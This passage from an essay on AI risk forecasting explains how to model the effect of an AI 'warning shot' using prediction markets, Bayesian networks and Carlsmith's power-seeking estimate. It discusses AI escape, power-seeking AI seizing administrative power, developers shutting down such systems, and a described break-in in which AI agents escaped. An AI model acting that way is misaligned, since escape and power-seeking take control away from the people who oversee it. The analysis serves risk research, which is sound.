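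For legislation, the nearest substitute is Hanson's idea, which dynomight describes, of letting bets on an election stand only if the vote is so close that the result is nearly random. A market could likewise let bets on a bill stand only if it passes or fails by one or two votes. But the estimate would apply only to narrow results, and a law that barely passes may not last.

### Nobody collects after extinction

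If catastrophe means extinction, a contract that pays out on catastrophe is worthless to its owner, so traders who care only about money have no reason to buy it at any price, with or without a warning shot. Both conditional prices would fall towards zero, and the gap between them would disappear. In practice, some people bet to make a point. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, noted that many of these markets are in effect polls weighted by how much play money each person has.

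Traders could instead bet on an outcome that leaves people alive to collect. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports forecasts on Metaculus for a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years, from any cause. On Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and bet play money, seven traders in *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* put the chance at 5% in March 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented there that AI would kill everyone in most cases where this happened, so the market in effect covers only a huge disaster that leaves Manifold running. A warning shot could make that disaster less likely without much changing the chance of extinction, or the reverse.

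A market on the response might work better than one on catastrophe, because it would settle sooner and traders would be alive to collect. In the worked model, the probability of a strong response within three years is 0.5 with a shot and 0.1 without. Nothing in the model influences both the shot and the response, so the difference between the conditional prices would be the shot's causal effect, even without randomization. Real prices would be partly confounded, because the quality of institutions affects both the shot and the response. They also would not show how much a strong response reduces the risk of catastrophe.

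*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a way to pay forecasters without waiting for an outcome. Forecasters give estimates one after another, each seeing the earlier ones, and after each estimate the market has a small chance of ending. The organiser then treats the last estimate as a stand-in for the truth and pays earlier forecasters according to how much they moved the market towards it. The last few get a flat fee because scores so close to the end are unreliable.

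Because forecasters are paid according to the last forecaster's prediction rather than an observed outcome, a researcher could ask the causal question directly, such as how likely catastrophe would be if a power cut had prevented the warning shot. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But the proof assumes that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the information they have received. This assumption poorly describes the worried participants and sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. If the last forecaster were a sceptic, a worried forecaster would earn more by predicting what sceptics think than by reporting their own belief.

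### The markets that exist

Manifold's market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* stood at 18% with 69 traders in December 2025, up from 16% with 67 traders that April. A yes resolution required a single event that led at least two organisations from a list of six to shift sharply towards alignment work. The list includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. However alarming the Hugging Face break-in was, it would count only if a second company on the list had also made such a shift.

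This definition builds a strong response into the event. In the worked model, the probability of catastrophe is 0.193 unconditionally, 0.2625 after a shot, and 0.175 after a shot with a strong response. Traders betting on catastrophe conditional on this market resolving yes would therefore make warning shots look like good news, even if they agreed with everyone else about AI.

A separate market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, uses questions from the conditional trees study. It asks whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. On 9 May 2026 it had two traders and these prices:

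| Supposed event | If it happens | If not |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over administrative power by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |

It also gave 66% if an AI catastrophe before 2050 was followed by an insufficient response and 4% if the response was sufficient. This 62-point gap mixes the value of a good response with what such a response would reveal, as the 2023 estimates for a pause did.

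The prices are also inconsistent with each other. The overall probability has to lie between the two figures in each row, so the revenue row implies at most 13%. In May 2025, eight traders in Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* put the chance of such a shutdown at 66%. Combined with the second row, that gives an overall probability of about 34%.

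## Entering both effects in a risk model

A conditional estimate from a survey or a market often becomes an input to a larger calculation. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, for example, asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. Whatever method analysts choose, they need to know what an estimate already includes before adjusting it, or they can get a bad answer from a good estimate.

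### Four ways to get the wrong number

In the worked model, whose inputs are invented, the correct probability of catastrophe after a warning shot is 0.2625. Four easy mistakes give something else:

| What the analyst does | Result | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Updates alignment difficulty, then multiplies by the relative risk of 1.36 | 0.45 | Counts the evidence twice |
| Takes the forecaster's 0.2625, then lowers it because people will respond | 0.21 | Counts the response twice |
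| Updates difficulty but leaves the response as it was | 0.33 | Omits the response |
| Strengthens the response but leaves difficulty as it was | 0.17 | Omits the evidence |

In the first row, the analyst raises the probability that alignment is hard from 0.4 to 0.667, which puts the risk at 0.3325 if people respond only as they would have without a shot. The analyst then multiplies this by 1.36, the ratio that forecasters gave for a warning shot, and gets about 0.452. This counts the update about difficulty twice, because forecasters arrived at 1.36 partly by making the same update. The result is higher than the model allows, since the risk after a shot is only 0.375 even if alignment is certainly hard.

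The second mistake is harder to catch because 0.21 looks reasonable. In this model, the response to a warning shot cuts the risk by about 21%, and the analyst takes 21% off an estimate that already includes that cut. The analyst can't tell from 0.2625 alone whether the forecaster thought about regulators, so the analyst has to ask her.

Omitting the response is a natural mistake for people who study AI systems rather than governments. An event tree, a method engineers developed for nuclear reactors, makes it easy to omit the evidence. Jackson and colleagues describe the tree as starting from an initial failure and branching on whether each safety measure works. This suits a burst pipe, which may be little evidence about the rest of the plant. An analyst who starts a tree from an AI escape and works forward through the responses can easily forget that the escape should also change the probabilities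 on the later branches. The analyst would then report that the risk had fallen from 0.193 to 0.17 after an AI escaped.

### Why a relative risk doesn't transfer

Multiplying by someone else's relative risk can give a wrong estimate even if the analyst makes no other adjustment. The table below varies only the worked model's initial probability that alignment is hard.

| P(hard) before a shot | P(U) | P(U given W) | Relative risk |
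|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 1.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.193 | 0.2625 | 1.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.341 | 0.349 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.96 |

These four forecasters agree completely on how informative a shot is and how people would respond to it. The most pessimistic one still has a relative risk below 1, because she was already nearly sure that alignment is hard. She would learn little from a shot, so the benefit of the response outweighs the bad news.

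The experts' and superforecasters' relative risks in the conditional trees study might differ because the two groups disagreed about warning shots, or only about how dangerous AI was to begin with.

An analyst using a forecaster's work should borrow the likelihood ratio of 3 and the effect of a strong response as separate inputs, because both are the same in every row of the table.

### Building the model

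A risk model can keep the two effects separate by representing difficulty and response as different variables in a Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues list two advantages of such networks. They show which variables depend on which, where simpler models often treat them as independent, and they can incorporate new evidence as it arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the second advantage as belief updating, in which an observation about one variable changes the probabilities of the others through the links between them.

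For a warning shot, the procedure is:

1. **Separate the variables.** Include alignment difficulty, the shot, the response and catastrophe, with the four arrows between them.
2. **Date every input.** The starting probability of hard alignment has to come from before the shot.
3. **Update difficulty.** With a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability of hard alignment rises from 0.4 to 0.667.
4. **Shift the response.** The probability of a strong response rises from 0.1 to 0.5.
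5. **Combine them.** The risk is 0.667 × 0.375 + 0.333 × 0.0375 = 0.2625.
6. **Compare the result with the forecaster's direct estimate.** Don't multiply or average the two.
7. **Replace expectations with facts.** Once people know how governments responded, the risk becomes 0.175 for a strong response or 0.35 for a weak one.

The dates in the second step matter because without them an analyst can count the same shot twice. Suppose an analyst asks a forecaster in December 2026 how likely it is that alignment is hard, and she says 0.667, having already taken the Hugging Face break-in into account. If the analyst then enters the break-in as a new shot, the probability rises to 0.857 and the risk to 0.33. This mistake is easy to make because the break-in is the sort of event an analyst would want in the model.

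The third step works best with likelihoods that the forecaster wrote down before the incident. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. A forecaster who has just spent a week reading about escaped AI agents may struggle to estimate how often agents would escape if alignment were easy.

Network software can do steps three to five at once if the analyst enters the shot as an observation. If the analyst enters it as an intervention, the software cuts the arrow from difficulty to the shot and returns 0.1725.

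A mismatch in the sixth step can come from an arrow missing from the diagram as well as from a wrong number. If a forecaster's direct estimate is 0.40, pessimism about governments can't explain it, because the model gives only 0.35 even if a weak response is certain. She must think that alignment is even more likely to be hard than the model assumes, that catastrophe is more likely if alignment is hard, or that the incident would do damage the diagram leaves out.

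Who supplies the inputs also matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) keeps the same group of experts throughout, because estimating some of a model's parameters helps people estimate the others. Safety researchers could instead estimate difficulty and political scientists the response, which would let each group answer the question it knows best. But they would have to agree on what a "strong response" involves, so that whoever judges how much it would help is judging the response the political scientists had in mind.

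### Carlsmith's estimate as a risk model

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains one of the best-known multi-step estimates. It concerns existential catastrophe by 2070, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. His 2021 probabilities are each conditional on the premises before:

| Premise | Probability | What it assumes about warnings and responses |
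|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | Nothing |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Nothing |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Regulation, liability and testing haven't made the unsafe ones unattractive |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Nobody responded adequately to earlier warning shots |
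| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | Attempts at correction failed |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing |

The product is about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate but didn't publish new figures for each premise, so the 2021 figures are the ones to use.

The fourth premise includes the response to warning shots most explicitly. Carlsmith expects "a good number of warning shots" before any failure this large, and the chance that people respond well to them is one of his main reasons for going no higher than 65%. The third premise includes responses less directly. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* took him to mean that warning shots will have made people afraid, so they probably won't deploy doubtful systems. The fifth premise allows for the world to respond effectively after a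 trillion-dollar disaster.

His 5% already accounts for governments reacting to warning shots, so lowering it for that reason counts the response twice. Applying the worked model's 21% discount would wrongly reduce the estimate to about 4%.

An analyst has to split the fourth premise to see how the response affects the risk. Suppose people have a 50% chance of responding adequately to early warning shots, and the trillion-dollar failure has a 40% chance of happening if they do and a 90% chance if they don't. These figures are invented, but they average to Carlsmith's 65%. With his other premises unchanged, the risk of existential catastrophe is 3.2% after an adequate response and 7.1% after an inadequate one.

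The response probably affects the fifth premise too, since a world that ignored the early warnings will be worse at containing the disaster. Suppose the chance of permanent disempowerment after the trillion-dollar failure is 17.5% if the early response was adequate and 50% if it wasn't. The failure is itself evidence of an inadequate response and raises the probability of one from 50% to 69%, so the average chance of disempowerment is still Carlsmith's 40%. The overall estimate is also still 5.1%, but it is now the average of 1.4% with an adequate response and 8.9% without one. With Carlsmith's published numbers unchanged, an inadequate response now multiplies the risk by about six instead of roughly doubling it.

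An analyst who forgot that the failure is a bad sign about the response would weight the 17.5% and the 50% equally and get a total of 4.3%. Carlsmith warns about this sort of error, writing that people may find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have turned out true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

The Hugging Face break-in, a real warning shot, bears on the first premise because it showed what AI systems can do, and on the third because OpenAI didn't want its models to behave that way. If it raised the probability of the third premise from 40% to 50%, for example, the total would go from 5.1% to 6.4%. For the fourth premise, Carlsmith already expected warning shots, so the arrival of one is no reason to assume a better response than he did. The quality of the response is the main new evidence for that premise, and most of that evidence comes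 later.

Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He offers it as a partial check against biases that come from using many premises. It doesn't help with warning shots because its last premise covers everything from the first deployment to the final catastrophe, with no separate step for the response.

### Several warning shots

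The worked model asks only whether a shot occurs, but there may be many. Suppose each new shot is three times as likely if alignment is hard, the shots are otherwise independent, and the chance of a strong response stays at 0.5. The table compares the correct risk with the result of multiplying 0.193 by 1.36 for each shot:

| Shots | P(hard) | Correct risk | Risk from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
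| 1 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.947 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.37 | 1.21 |

Multiplying gives a probability of 121% after six shots. The correct figure levels off because all the shots are evidence about whether alignment is hard. By the third, the forecaster is almost sure that it is, so she learns little more about it from further shots. The figure should level off even sooner in practice, because real incidents aren't fully independent.

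The benefits of responding also level off, because Congress can't pass the same law again after each shot. In this model, a strong response can remove at most half the risk, but an analyst who took 21% off the remaining risk for each shot would have cut it by 51% after three. A second shot might still help by reviving a stalled bill, so its effect on the response needs its own estimate.

Later shots are also evidence about whether earlier responses worked, which is much harder to observe than whether a law has passed. Suppose an effective response to the first shot would halve the chance of a second, and a forecaster gives an even chance that the response was effective. If a second shot occurs, she should lower her probability that the response was effective to one in three. A model with several shots therefore needs an arrow from each response to the next shot, and the analyst has to go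 through the shots in order.

### Four events rated together

The conditional trees study shows how far multiplication can go wrong with real forecasts. Asked about four events one at a time, superforecasters gave these average relative risks, rounded:

| Supposed event | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| AI takes over administrative power by 2030 | 13 |
| Experts judge by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be cheap and practical | 1.9 |
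| AI causes over a million deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | 23 |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 2.4 |

The product is about 1,360. Their average probability of extinction was 0.25%, so multiplying would raise it to 340%.

McCaslin and colleagues later asked seven superforecasters about the four events together. For each of the sixteen combinations of events happening or not happening, the forecasters gave the probability of that combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100%, and the form showed each forecaster the overall risk that their answers implied. In their forecasts, the risk of extinction was 10.7 times the average if all four events happened and 0.3 times the average if none did.

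The two surveys differ in too many other ways for the fall from 1,360 to 10.7 to measure how much the events overlap. The 13 for administrative power comes mostly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The others' relative risks averaged about 1. Leaving out that one person's answer reduces the product from 1,360 to roughly 105. One strong opinion also accounts for much of the 23.

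The baseline also changed. The main survey took place in July 2023 and the combined one in early 2024, with a follow-up in May. In between, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their overall estimates, one of them from 1% to 4.2%, which helped raise the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%. With a baseline of 0.94%, even certain extinction would be a relative risk of only about 106.

Finally, the researchers averaged each person's relative risk in the first survey, but in the second they averaged the probabilities first and then divided one average by the other. If one forecaster goes from 0.1% to 10% and another stays at 1%, their relative risks are 100 and 1, which average 50.5. But their average probability goes from 0.55% to 5.5%, a relative risk of 10.

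Even so, the combined survey is the better guide to a world with several warnings, because its questions were about that world. The four events share causes. An AI that takes over a country's administration is the sort that developers might have to shut down, so either event would make the other less surprising.

Asking about every combination of events soon becomes impractical, since six events have 64 combinations. With more than about four events, it makes more sense to ask how likely each one is if alignment is hard and if it is easy, and have the network calculate the rest. Asking about a few of the combinations directly can then check the network's results.

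### Which quantity a decision needs

An analyst with a finished model can calculate many different numbers from it, and the right one depends on who is asking:

| Purpose | What to calculate | Worked model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what follows a shot that has happened | P(U given W) | 0.2625 |
| Judging a policy after a shot | Risk with a strong response and with a weak one | 0.175 and 0.35 |
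| Deciding whether to publish an alarming test result | Risk if the result is public and if it is secret | 0.2625 and 0.3325 |

A prediction should include the expected response, but a policy's value depends on what would happen without it. A strong response lowers the risk by 0.175 compared with a weak one, but after a shot there is already an even chance of a strong response. A senator whose vote would make a strong response certain therefore lowers the risk from 0.2625 to 0.175, a reduction of 0.0875. If the vote only raises the chance from 50% to 60%, the reduction is 0.0175. To estimate this reduction, the senator needs the effect of imposing the policy, not of learning that it passed. If good institutions make both strong laws and safety more likely, the analyst has to include institutions in the diagram and hold them fixed.

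In the worked model, a testing group that publishes an alarming result lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.070 compared with keeping the result secret. If the group instead compared the published result with a clean test, it would wrongly conclude that publishing is dangerous, because the risk is 0.2625 after the published result and 0.154 after a clean test. The 0.070 reduction assumes that publication gets the same reaction as a full warning shot. If a technical paper raised the chance of a strong response only from 0.1 to 0.2, it would lower the risk by 0.0175, and the group would have to weigh that reduction against anything in the paper that could help attackers.

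### Reporting an uncertain response

The response is probably the hardest input to defend, because there are historical precedents for almost any value. Carlsmith mentions that accidents contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in countries like the US, and he thinks these cuts may well have done more harm than good. He also mentions climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

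One way to be open about this is to show how the answer depends on it. The table gives the probability of catastrophe after a shot in the worked model, with the probability of hard alignment held at 0.667:

| What a strong response does to the risk | 20% chance of a strong response | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 20% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Cuts it by 10% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
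| Cuts it by 50% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Cuts it by 80% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

How well strong responses work matters more than anything else in the table if such responses are likely, but hardly matters if they are unlikely. A legislator should want to know which row is right before voting for a strong response.

Analysts often reduce such a table to a single range by drawing each input at random many times and looking at the spread of results. Drawing the inputs separately can give the wrong average if they are correlated. Suppose half of all possible worlds have competent governments, with an 80% chance of a strong response that cuts the risk by 80%, and the other half have incompetent ones, with a 20% chance of a strong response that cuts it by 20%. Both inputs average 50%, as in the worked model, but the average risk is 0.23 instead of 0.26 because strong responses are most common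 where they work best. Carlsmith reports a similar problem with his own estimate. Using low and high figures for every premise gave him a range of about 1% to about 40%. Sampling narrowed that range somewhat but missed some of the correlations.

The analyst should also state what uncertainty each range covers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, an expert's confidence interval expresses how unsure the expert is about an input, assuming that the model is right. It doesn't cover the chance that the arrows in the model's causal graph are wrong, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* calls the causal graph a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully. If experts disagree about whether a warning shot would slow a race between countries or speed it up, the analyst should publish a result for each view. Averaging the results could give a causal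 effect near zero, which neither side believes.

For the worked model, a short report might put the risk after a warning shot at 0.26, which averages two equally likely cases, a strong response with a risk of 0.175 and a weak one with a risk of 0.35. It would add that the 0.175 assumes a strong response halves the risk, which nobody has been able to test. Readers who think Congress is more or less likely to respond strongly could then substitute their own probability and recalculate the risk.
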